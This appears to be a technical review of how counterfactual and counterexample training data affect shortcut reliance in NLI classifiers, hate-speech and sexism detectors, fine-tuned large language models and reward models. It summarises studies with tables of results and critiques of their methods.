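The causal argument treats everything that determines the label as a single feature, which the editor changes completely. Real edits usually change only part of it. For example, if the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something", an editor can turn entailment into contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the model learns to ignore the number, as it would any other unedited word.

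*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) works out the consequences in another linear model. The label *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has a vector of intended features with mean *y*μᵣ and a vector of shortcut features with mean *y*μₛ. Both mean vectors have length 1, and every feature has variance 1 around its mean. The shortcut predicts the label as well as the intended features do in the training data but is random in the test data.

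Without revisions, least squares weights the intended and shortcut features equally, at μᵣ/3 and μₛ/3. The ideal model ignores the shortcut features and gives the intended ones weights of μᵣ/2. If editors move all the intended features to the other label's mean, training on seeds and revisions together recovers the ideal model.

Suppose the editors change only some of the intended features. Let μ₁ be the part of μᵣ that belongs to the edited features, and let *a* be its squared length, a number between 0 and 1. The unedited features no longer predict the label in the combined data, so the model gives zero weight to them and to the shortcut. Its weights on the edited features are μ₁/(1 + a).

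Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's output on the test data. Without revisions, this is 1/6. For incomplete edits, write U for the edited features' contribution μ₁·x₁ and V for the corresponding contribution of the unedited intended features. The ideal output is (U + V)/2 and the model's output is U/(1 + a), so the error is

E[(U + V)²]/4 + E[U²]/(1 + a)² − E[(U + V)U]/(1 + a)
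= 1/2 + a/(1 + a) − 2a/(1 + a)
= (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

| Training data | Error | Accuracy on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| No revisions | 1/6 | 76.0% |
| Revisions, *a* = 0.2 | 1/3 | 67.3% |
| Revisions, *a* = 0.5 | 1/6 | 76.0% |
| Revisions, *a* = 0.8 | 1/18 | 81.4% |
| Revisions, *a* = 1 | 0 | 84.1% |

Editing a small part of the intended features doubles the error, while editing most of them cuts it to a third. Revisions start to help when *a* exceeds 1/2. The accuracy column, which comes from the normal distribution, shows the same threshold.

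The paper gives a different threshold, (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767, because its appendix treats the average of UV as zero. But U and V both follow the label, so they are correlated, and the average is *a*(1 − *a*). Including that term moves the threshold to 1/2. With this correction, edits that are too narrow still do worse than no edits, so the main conclusion holds.

The model also shows why revisions often lower accuracy on the original kind of data. If the shortcut works in the test data as it did in training, the model without revisions gets 92.1% right. Even perfect edits then lower accuracy by about eight points.

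### Does one kind of edit help with another?

Joshi and He looked for the same problem in real data by sorting Kaushik's NLI revisions into six types, using simple linguistic rules:

- **Negation:** adding or removing a word such as "not"
- **Quantifier:** changing a number or quantity, such as "many" to "three"
- **Word replacement:** changing a few words without changing their parts of speech, such as "swimming" to "running"
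- **Insertion:** only adding words, such as "tall" before "man"
- **Deletion:** only removing words
- **Phrase replacement:** changing a short phrase while keeping the rest of the sentence structure, such as "saw" to "had just met"

They trained RoBERTa on 700 seeds and 700 revisions of one type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Only the three largest types had enough examples for training. Each test set contained seeds and revisions of one type. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the mean accuracy over five training runs on one sample of the data, each with a different random seed. The second is the mean over five different samples.

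| Edits in the test | Ordinary SNLI | Trained on word replacements | Trained on insertions | Trained on phrase replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 75.2 / 75.1 | 79.7 / 81.8 | 67.8 / 71.1 | 77.1 / 77.2 |
| Insertion | 74.9 / 71.4 | 68.6 / 74.0 | 79.3 / 79.0 | 76.4 / 76.6 |
| Phrase replacement | 76.8 / 73.8 | 71.5 / 74.9 | 70.5 / 71.7 | 75.3 / 75.4 |
| Quantifier | 74.4 / 69.1 | 69.9 / 72.4 | 66.3 / 68.2 | 71.3 / 70.8 |
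| Negation | 69.3 / 66.8 | 66.0 / 68.8 | 55.0 / 57.8 | 66.8 / 67.3 |
| Deletion | 65.8 / 63.6 | 61.8 / 67.0 | 69.8 / 68.8 | 70.2 / 70.4 |

Joshi and He found that training on insertions gave 79.3% accuracy on insertions but only 55.0% on negation, compared with 69.3% on negation after training on ordinary data. They base their main argument on this result. Training on word replacements did worse than training on ordinary data on all five other types of edit.

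The second set of figures, averaged over five samples and reported in the paper's appendix, is considerably different. Word replacements and phrase replacements both beat ordinary data on every type of edit. Only insertions still did harm, on four of the other five types. The largest loss was nine points on the negation test, or about seven answers, since that test has only 80 examples. Training on one type of edit can clearly hurt performance on others, but it usually doesn't.

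A larger base of ordinary data also seems to prevent the harm. Joshi and He trained on 7,000 SNLI pairs, a tenth of them revisions of one type. When the revisions were insertions, accuracy on negation was 77.3%, the same as with only ordinary data. Their results on BoolQ were mostly positive. When they replaced 683 of the 9,427 training questions with questions edited by word replacement, accuracy rose on all five types they tested, including from 61.0% to 70.8% on quantifiers. Adding a few hundred counterexamples to a full training set is much closer to these experiments than to the one with 1,400 pairs.

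### Variety, quantity and the choice of model

If narrow edits are the problem, more varied ones should help on outside data. Joshi and He started with insertions alone and added one type of edit at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 pairs. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types. However, they tried only one starting point, and insertions were the type that transferred worst, so part of the rise may come from using fewer insertions.

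With fewer than about 2,000 training examples, models trained on seeds and revisions were more accurate on MNLI than models trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. Beyond that, accuracy with the revised data levelled off, and the ordinary data gave better results. A plausible reason is that new ordinary pairs continue to add new kinds of inference, while editors keep making the same few kinds of change.

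The effect also depended on the starting model. BERT scored 59.7% on MNLI after training on ordinary SNLI pairs and 60.2% after training on revised data. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 73.8% with the ordinary pairs and 70.0% with the revised data. RoBERTa could probably learn much of what the revisions teach from ordinary pairs alone, and training on revised data still meant losing the variety of the ordinary pairs.

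Revision also strengthened two heuristics that one might have expected it to weaken. Huang and colleagues suspected this from the results on the negation test. Joshi and He then counted the examples and found that, among hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't", contradictions made up a larger share of the revised data than of the seeds. Models trained on the revised data scored 49.6% on the negation stress test, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary data. On MNLI pairs that contained a negation but weren't contradictions, they scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3%.

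The pattern for word overlap was similar. Among pairs where the premise contained more than 90% of the hypothesis words, the share labelled "entailment" was higher in the revised data. Models trained on either kind of data got less than 10% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, so HANS was too hard to show whether the revisions had made models rely more on word overlap.

### Sexism and hate speech

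The same trade-offs affect real users when classifiers moderate online posts. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, compared models for sentiment, sexism and hate speech. They kept the training set the same size and replaced part of it with revisions, such as "AI should not commentate on sport" for the sexist original "Females should not commentate on sport". Revisions made up half the training data for sentiment and hate speech, but a quarter for sexism, because that dataset had revisions only from sexist to non-sexist.

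The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, multiplied by 100. Each arrow goes from the score using only original data to the score using data with revisions.

| Task | BERT, same source | BERT, other source | Logistic regression, same source | Logistic regression, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89 → 85 | 83 → 85 | 86 → 81 | 58 → 74 |
| Sexism | 84 → 81 | 56 → 66 | 79 → 72 | 50 → 55 |
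| Hate speech | 98 → 93 | 63 → 66 | 92 → 72 | 49 → 57 |

Every model got worse on data like its training data and better on data from other sources, as the linear model with nearly complete edits would predict. Sen and colleagues also varied the share of revisions used to train logistic regression. As that share grew, scores on data from other sources rose and then fell. An equal mix of originals and revisions worked best overall.

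About 79% of the sexism revisions changed a gendered word, so a word like "women" often appeared in the sexist version of a post but not in the non-sexist one. In the logistic regression, the weight of "women" as a sign of sexism rose from 3.67 to 6.08, and that of "woman" from 2.39 to 4.31. Such words appear in most sexist posts but also in many harmless ones, including posts by people reporting sexism they have experienced.

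Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested for this problem directly. One of their test sets contained only outside posts with gendered words or other identity terms. The other was HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases, many of which use identity terms harmlessly. They tested the sexism models only on the HateCheck cases about women. The table gives BERT's error rates in per cent. Separation, the measure from the previous section, is 100 minus the sum of the two error rates.

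| Test | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed | Macro F1 | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, outside posts | 16 → 37 | 64 → 33 | 57 → 65 | 20 → 30 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32 → 49 | 57 → 41 | 49 → 53 | 11 → 10 |
| Hate speech, outside posts | 36 → 43 | 44 → 24 | 60 → 65 | 20 → 33 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24 → 8 | 35 → 13 | 67 → 88 | 41 → 79 |

F1 rose in every row, but in three of the four rows the model also flagged more harmless posts. On the 1,046 non-sexist outside posts, false alarms rose from about 170 to about 390. In the second row, separation didn't improve, so the higher F1 came entirely from flagging posts more readily. Logistic regression flagged more harmless posts on all four tests.

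The hate-speech model's result on HateCheck is an exception. Sen and colleagues found that many of the cases that only the model trained on revisions got right contained positive statements about minorities. In the hate-speech data, 55% of the revisions changed a word that expresses feeling, while 23% changed an identity term. The model may have learned from these revisions that the attitude towards a group matters more than the mention of it.

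Experiments with separate types of edits support this explanation. Models trained only on edits that changed gendered or identity terms flagged the largest number of harmless HateCheck cases for both tasks. For hate speech, mixing these with other edits reduced the false alarms without lowering F1.

### Where the disagreements come from

Some of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. In Huang's experiment, the same revised data beat the seeds alone but did not beat ordinary pairs. Whether edits are worth the money is a separate question that depends on how much an edited example costs relative to an ordinary one. None of these studies measured both costs in the same project.

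The gain differs between tasks even with matched baselines. With equal numbers of examples, the revisions by Kaushik's editors improved BERT by 3.3 points on Amazon reviews but by only half a point on MNLI. A likely reason is that sentiment depends heavily on words of praise and blame, which editors usually change and which mean much the same in any review. Entailment depends on negation, quantities, word order and knowledge of the world, and a single edit changes only one of these. In the linear model, *a* is probably large for sentiment and small for NLI.

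The outside tests also differ in how far the old shortcuts still work. In reviews of kitchen appliances, "horror" is a poor predictor of sentiment, so a model loses nothing by ignoring it. But MNLI's hypotheses share cues with SNLI's, such as negation in contradictions, so a model that has stopped using those cues gets fewer answers right on MNLI. A fairer test of a repair would use NLI data collected in a different way, alongside challenge sets for the known heuristics.

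The two papers by Sen and colleagues use the same training setup and differ mainly in what they measure. The first reports F1 on all outside posts, while the second counts errors on the posts where gendered words and identity terms are most likely to mislead the model. A moderation team would need both figures, because a model can improve on the first while wrongly flagging more posts by the people it should protect.

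Two results on MultiRC are harder to reconcile. Khashabi and colleagues found that training on edited questions gave better accuracy than training on a similar number of ordinary BoolQ questions. Joshi and He used the same edits but found that edited data did worse than ordinary data as the amount grew. Part of the difference may come from the metric, since Joshi and He reported F1 instead of accuracy because the answers are unbalanced. Some may also be due to chance, since Khashabi and colleagues' version of the test had only 260 questions.

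## Counterexamples when fine-tuning large language models for these tasks

Most of the repairs described so far involved models the size of BERT, which can't do NLI until they have trained on labelled pairs. Large language models have billions of parameters and can attempt the task from a written instruction, or prompt. Developers usually fine-tune them to improve a classifier that already works. A repair must therefore address heuristics the model already had as well as any that fine-tuning adds.

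### Word overlap in larger models

Several recent studies report HANS scores for newer models. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o without examples and fine-tuned BERT for comparison. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, with a few examples in the prompt. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B after fine-tuning on a small part of MNLI. Because the two halves of HANS are the same size, separation is twice the overall accuracy, minus 100.

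| Model | How the study used it | MNLI | HANS | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Fine-tuned on MNLI | 84 | 52 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Prompted with a few examples | Not given | 52.3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned on part of MNLI | 92.0 | 69.6 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned on part of MNLI | 92.8 | 72.2 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted without examples | 91 | 82 | 64 |

The two fine-tuned language models show the same bias toward entailment as earlier models. On HANS, Llama got 99.9% of the entailed pairs right and 39.2% of the others, and Qwen got 99.2% and 45.1%. Both did worse overall than the much smaller RoBERTa-base, which scored 74.1% when Tu and colleagues trained it on all of MNLI. A shortage of counterexamples may be the reason, as in Utama's few-shot experiments. The comparison doesn't include untuned Llama or Qwen, so it doesn't show how much of the bias came from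 fine-tuning.

GPT-4o did better than the crowdworkers McCoy and colleagues tested (76%) but worse than the linguists (97%). Even if it got every entailed pair right, it must have got at least 64% of the non-entailed pairs right, so it doesn't simply follow the overlap heuristic. However, HANS has been public since 2019, and newer models' pretraining data may include it.

Min, Yang and Wein also added to the prompt a diagram of each sentence's meaning, showing who did what to whom. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS, which on its own would have looked like a repair, but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, and the model answered "non-entailment" more often.

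Training on text that a language model wrote doesn't necessarily strengthen the overlap heuristic. Zhang and Pavlick took Llama-2-7B classifiers from six stages of MNLI training and trained each further on randomly chosen synthetic pairs. HANS scores didn't fall consistently, unlike in their experiment with deliberately biased pairs. In most settings, though, further training on real MNLI pairs helped more or did less harm.

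*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that prompted models tended to be more accurate on NLI with metaphors when the two sentences shared more of their wording. This is only a correlation, and pairs with similar wording may simply be easier.

### Teaching the rule in words

Large language models can also learn new shortcuts when fine-tuned for classification. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors* used synthetic patient descriptions with five possible diagnoses. Some training descriptions included an early suggestion that was right 70% of the time but added no clinical evidence. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right diagnosis 65.8% of the time without a suggestion and 37.0% of the time with a misleading one.

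Instead of counterexamples, the paper's remedy uses written statements of the intended rule and the misleading one. Training minimises

L + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

Here L is the ordinary loss, L₊ is the loss when the prompt also states the intended rule, and L₋ is the loss when it states the misleading rule. Subtracting L₋ discourages the model from reaching the correct answer using the misleading rule. At test time, the prompt contains neither rule.

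With this loss, accuracy under misleading suggestions rose to 45.2%, still far below the 68.2% without suggestions. On the non-entailed half of HANS, Llama improved from 39.2% to 47.5% and Qwen from 45.1% to 50.3%, while accuracy on the entailed half barely changed. Adding only the intended rule to each training prompt gave 42.3% and 43.4%, so stating the rule was not enough.

The same method improved detection of toxic comments that mention gender. The F1 score for the toxic label rose from 0.59 to 0.77 for Llama and from 0.49 to 0.70 for Qwen. As with Sen's classifiers, a higher F1 doesn't show whether the models stopped treating gender words as a sign of toxicity.

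### Fine-tuning through an API with a fixed budget

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models only through an API, an online interface that accepts training examples but doesn't let the customer change the loss. This rules out the penalties and reweighting methods described earlier. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, looked for a remedy that changes only the data. They fixed the budget at 10,000 SNLI pairs and averaged each fine-tuning result over five runs. (The paper appears to be a revised version of Stacey's work on closed-source models mentioned earlier, so the two aren't independent evidence.)

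The out-of-domain tests fall into two groups. The harder group contains three rounds of ANLI, whose writers tried to fool NLI models, and WANLI. It also contains a set of implied entailments and COPA-NLI, where the task is to pick the more likely of two causes or effects. The easier group contains both parts of MNLI, a version of FEVER, science questions from SciTail, and the less subtle pairs from the dataset that supplied the implied entailments.

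| Model | Training | SNLI | Harder tests | Easier tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 SNLI pairs | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 SNLI pairs | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | All of SNLI | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |

Fine-tuning improved both language models on SNLI but made them much worse on the harder tests. They still did far better on those tests than DeBERTa-large, a smaller BERT-style model trained on more than fifty times as many pairs.

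Splitting the tests into harder and easier groups slightly exaggerates the damage from fine-tuning. Stacey and colleagues called a test hard if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, so tests where fine-tuning did a lot of harm ended up in the harder group. Averaged over all eleven tests, scores fell by 4.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 5.0 for Gemini.

The prompts may also account for some of the drop. Prompts for the untuned models included three examples with step-by-step reasoning, while the fine-tuning data contained only labels. Fine-tuning may therefore have led the models to answer directly instead of reasoning step by step, which is a different problem from learning SNLI's shortcuts.

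#### Which replacement examples helped

Stacey and colleagues then replaced up to 1,500 of the 10,000 pairs, keeping the label balance the same. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Replacement examples | SNLI | Harder tests | Easier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Random SNLI pairs | 92.6 | 59.5 | 79.2 |
| Pairs the fine-tuned model got wrong | 92.3 | 59.4 | 78.6 |
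| Pairs with three SNLI hypotheses joined together | 92.6 | 60.8 | 78.9 |
| Pairs the untuned model rated most difficult | 92.7 | 60.5 | 79.9 |
| Pairs the fine-tuned model was least certain about | 92.8 | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| Short pairs written by the untuned model | 92.5 | 58.8 | 83.3 |
| Long, complex pairs written by the untuned model | 92.3 | 60.9 | 82.2 |

Each joined hypothesis combined three hypotheses from pairs with the same premise. It was labeled a contradiction if any of the three was a contradiction, and neutral if none was a contradiction but at least one was neutral. GPT-4o-mini wrote the generated pairs, on subjects the tests didn't cover. In the complex version, each pair had a four-sentence premise and a hypothesis that depended on several parts of it. The researchers kept a generated pair only if eight separate predictions agreed on its label.

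Short generated pairs restored all the performance lost on the easier tests. Random SNLI pairs had no effect, so the gain came from the content of the new examples. In Huang's experiment, by contrast, revised SNLI pairs did no better than the same number of ordinary ones. One likely reason for the difference is that revisions stay close to their seeds, while the generated pairs introduced new subjects. When Stacey and colleagues trained on MNLI, which already covers several genres, generated pairs barely affected performance on the easier tests.

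On the harder tests, the best replacement recovered only 1.5 of the 5.1 points lost. Over twenty runs, the gain was only 0.9 points, though it was statistically significant. About four fifths of that gain came from COPA-NLI, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.9%. The average on the other five tests rose by only 0.2 points. This is therefore weak evidence that uncertain examples help with difficult inference in general.

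Long, complex pairs raised Gemini's score on the harder tests from 65.9% to 68.7%, still eight points below the untuned model. The third model, Command R, fell from 59.5% to 58.2% on those tests but improved on the easier ones. Its generated examples came from GPT-4o-mini rather than Command R itself.

Choosing pairs that the fine-tuned model got wrong didn't help, probably because of label errors. The researchers checked 50 examples per method and disagreed with 54% of the labels on these pairs, compared with 24% for the uncertain pairs and 4% for ordinary SNLI. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues succeeded with hard examples, but they used weak models to find them, and weak models make many mistakes on correctly labelled pairs. When a strong model's prediction differs from the label, the label is more likely to be wrong.

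None of these methods targets a named heuristic, and Stacey and colleagues didn't test on HANS. A higher average on eleven datasets doesn't show whether the models rely less on word overlap.

### When the model remembers the hypothesis as true

Pretraining can also create attestation bias, a shortcut that has little to do with the wording of the pair. A model with this bias labels a hypothesis as entailed because it learned the statement as true during pretraining, even when the premise doesn't support it. For example, "George Bush lives in Texas" doesn't entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but a model that learned the second statement may label the pair as entailment.

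Models differ greatly in how much they rely on believability when judging syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares each answer with both the argument's validity and the believability of its conclusion. GPT-OSS-20B's answers matched validity 99.5% of the time and believability 51.6% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B's answers matched believability more often than validity, by 14.5 percentage points. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.3 70B's answers, though it is larger than GPT-OSS-20B, matched validity more often than believability by only 3.5 points.

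#### Building counterfactual pairs

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, tried to reduce attestation bias through training. An entailment graph records which relations between things imply which others. They built their training data in four steps:

1. A parser extracts relations from news articles, and another program identifies the type of each person, place or thing involved.
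2. A similarity score based on which relations occur with the same people and places identifies likely entailments, such as "person X was assassinated in location Y" implying "person X died in location Y".
3. The program makes non-entailed pairs by substituting another relation between the same types.
4. It fills in random names of the right types. One resulting premise is "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London", and its hypothesis is "Steve Jobs died in London".

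The final training set had 5,500 entailed and 5,500 non-entailed pairs, whereas Min's inversions did not have equal numbers of both labels. With random names, almost no hypothesis describes something the model has memorized, so memorization can't help distinguish the two labels. The entailed pairs are counterexamples to the memory heuristic, which would label a hypothesis like the one about Steve Jobs as non-entailed.

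#### Two tests of the bias

The first test uses Levy/Holt, an NLI dataset about named people, places and organisations. Cheng and colleagues replaced the relation in each premise with a random one, as in the George Bush example, so almost no pair should be entailed. (An earlier manual check had found that 9.6% of such pairs still were.) They separately asked each model whether it considered the hypothesis true. The bias score, in percentage points, is

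P(answers "entailed" | considers the hypothesis true) − P(answers "entailed" | doesn't)

The second test replaces the names in both sentences without changing the correct label. For example, "Elon Musk was the Governor of Paris" entails "Elon Musk is a politician from Paris". One version uses very common names and another uses rare ones. A similar test replaces ordinary nouns in SNLI, such as "apple" with "book".

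The table shows results before and after fine-tuning. The last three columns give the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks entailed pairs above others. Better models have a higher area and a lower bias score.

| Model | Bias score | Original Levy/Holt | Levy/Holt with common names | SNLI with new nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 → 7.6 | 69.3 → 71.5 | 61.0 → 68.9 | 76.1 → 77.9 |
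| Mistral-7B | 33.0 → 13.0 | 69.8 → 72.8 | 60.0 → 72.3 | 78.2 → 80.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 → 6.0 | 66.9 → 73.7 | 59.1 → 71.0 | 78.3 → 80.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 → 8.3 | 77.4 → 77.5 | 69.6 → 76.7 | 80.3 → 83.3 |

The bias score could fall simply because a model predicts "entailed" less often overall. The gains with new names are better evidence, since a general shift in answers wouldn't improve this measure. They were larger for common names than for rare ones, as expected if the models had relied on memory. On unaltered SNLI, no model's performance changed by more than one point.

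The experiment doesn't show that the random names caused the improvement. Cheng and colleagues ran a control with mismatched relations, which brought ranking performance close to chance. This shows that correct entailments matter, but training on wrong ones should hurt any model. A more useful control would be to train on the same relations with their original names, or on the same number of ordinary NLI pairs.

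The researchers also varied the number of training pairs, using the same learning rate for both sizes of Llama.

| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B, bias score | Llama-3-70B, bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| 2,000 | 14.0 | 18.6 |
| 5,000 | 12.3 | 11.9 |
| 11,000 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| 18,000 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

The larger model barely improved with the first 2,000 pairs. Stronger pretraining had usually reduced the number of counterexamples needed to correct a model's reliance on word overlap, but here the model had also learned the shortcut during pretraining. A different learning rate might still have changed the larger model's result.

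### Counterexamples in the prompt

Putting counterexamples in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't cause forgetting. In 2023, Si and colleagues prompted GPT-3 models with examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models had clear biases toward some features over others, such as sentiment over punctuation. Instructions could shift these biases but often failed to overcome the strongest ones.

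Mosbach and colleagues, also in 2023, compared prompting with 16 examples to fine-tuning on 16 examples. According to Stacey and colleagues, fine-tuning gave better out-of-domain performance for larger models. They contrast this with 2025 work by Lampinen and colleagues, who found fine-tuning less robust than prompting on reversals and other rules.

In Stacey's results, prompting beat fine-tuning on the harder tests, but the prompt had three examples and the training set had 10,000. This doesn't contradict Mosbach's finding, because thousands of examples from one source give a model far more opportunity to learn that source's patterns. The damage also came early, as GPT-4o-mini scored about the same on the harder tests after 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 SNLI pairs.

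A few counterexamples in the prompt don't seem to be enough. Min, Yang and Wein put five randomly chosen HANS examples in GPT-4o's prompt and got results similar to those without examples. About half of the five would usually be counterexamples. Cheng's four-example prompt included "If Google owns Youtube, then Google bought Youtube", with the answer "false". This is a counterexample to attestation bias because Google did buy YouTube. With this prompt, the untuned models still had bias scores between 19 and 33.

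Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered those bias scores by 3 to 11 points, while fine-tuning lowered them by 11 to 20. But the reasoning prompts worsened the ranking of entailed pairs on every test with replaced names or nouns. Part of this decline may come from the measure, which uses the probability of the final answer. After writing out its reasoning, a model may give every answer a probability close to 1, which makes the pairs harder to rank.

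These studies don't compare putting targeted counterexamples in a prompt with training on the same ones, so they can't show how many prompt examples would replace a training set.

### Which earlier findings have new evidence

The table compares the main findings from smaller models with the recent evidence.

| Finding from smaller models | Evidence from large language models |
|---|---|
| Training on MNLI leaves a strong overlap bias | Holds for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B |
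| The labels of overlapping pairs change how a model uses overlap | Holds for Llama-2-7B when the added pairs support the heuristic |
| A few hundred inversions improve other constructions | Not retested in these studies |
| Better pretraining reduces the number of counterexamples needed | Not retested for overlap; Llama-3-70B needed more pairs than Llama-3-8B for attestation bias |
| Training on hard examples reduces reliance on shortcuts | Small gains on other datasets, with no direct test of a heuristic |
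| Correcting one shortcut can strengthen another | Not retested in these studies |

The most important gap is that none of these studies repeated Min's experiment with a large language model, fine-tuning it with 100, 400 and 1,200 inversions and testing it on other constructions. The December 2025 pipeline described earlier used large models to write counterexamples, but trained only a small ELECTRA model on them. These studies also didn't directly measure how much large language models rely on negation words or hypothesis-only cues in NLI.

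GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 date from 2024, and none of the NLI results above comes from a model released in 2026. A team fine-tuning a newer model would need to measure its overlap bias before and after training on the ordinary data to decide whether to add counterexamples.

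## Counterexamples in reward models and assistant training

Developers also use classifiers to train assistants such as ChatGPT, and those classifiers can learn heuristics too. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. With x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the responses and r for the score, the usual formula is

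P(y₁ is better than y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ maps a difference of zero to 50% and a large positive difference to nearly 100%. Training raises the probability of the marked preferences, so a reward model is in effect a two-label classifier of pairs.

Its scores then steer the assistant. In best-of-N selection, the assistant writes N responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the assistant's weights to maximise

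average score − β × (divergence from the original assistant),

where β sets how strongly training discourages drift. With either method, whatever the reward model overrates becomes more common in the assistant's answers.

### How length can stand in for quality

These invented responses answer the question "How long should I boil an egg?"

| "Longer is better" | Preferred response | Rejected response |
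|---|---|---|
| Right | "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." | "Seven minutes." |
| Wrong | "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." | "Boiling an egg is a useful skill. The ideal time depends on many factors, so it is worth experimenting." |

In the 700,000 preference pairs that Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used for *RRM*, the preferred response was the longer one about 60% of the time. Full word overlap predicts the label much more reliably in MNLI, but it occurs in less than 1% of MNLI pairs, whereas almost any two responses differ in length. Word overlap may also matter in reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures biases that include the share of a response's words that repeat the user's question, and it cites the work on HANS.

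*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models for five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth). For each bias, GPT-4o wrote 100 pairs of responses meant to differ only in that feature, and three people judged each pair. The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often, so a strong preference isn't always a mistake.

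The pairs are not perfectly controlled. In the paper's example, the longer answer about the benefits of exercise also specifies at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers might find useful.

### Training against a named bias

To make counterexamples, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the reward models' training data in which neither response had the unwanted feature. GPT-4o added the feature to the rejected response, and the label stayed the same. They then trained each reward model further on the new pairs. For lists and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary examples.

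The table shows the changes in how often the reward models preferred the version with the feature and how often they disagreed with the human majority. Both changes are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Bias | Counterexamples | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
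| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | 750 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Preference for the feature fell in every row, but agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models' preference for lists was already about as strong as people's, and their preference for sycophancy was already weaker, so training against these features probably overcorrected. In every counterexample, the rejected response had the feature, much as all of Min's inversions were labeled "non-entailment".

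Average accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. A single model trained on 500 counterexamples each for length, jargon and vagueness lost about 0.9% on RewardBench, and its preference for longer responses fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. These results are promising for such small sets, but GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test rewrites from the same instructions. The experiment also compared the repaired models with the original reward models, not with models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, and it didn't use the repaired models to train an assistant.

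### Counterexamples without a named bias

Liu and colleagues (not the Liu of the inoculation study) avoided having to name the bias by borrowing responses from other prompts. For each original pair, they drew two other pairs and applied two rules:

- If one response belongs to the prompt and the other is borrowed, the one that belongs wins.
- If both are borrowed, they tie.

A short answer about eggs is therefore preferred over a long, well-formatted answer about taxes when the prompt is about eggs. The same response can be preferred under its own prompt and rejected under another, so its length and formatting become less useful for predicting the label. Each original pair yields 14 new ones, most of them too easy for the model to learn much from. Liu and colleagues scored half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. This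 increased the training set from 700,000 to 2.4 million examples.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain was largest on difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The larger set also gave the model over three times as much training, which may account for part of the gain.

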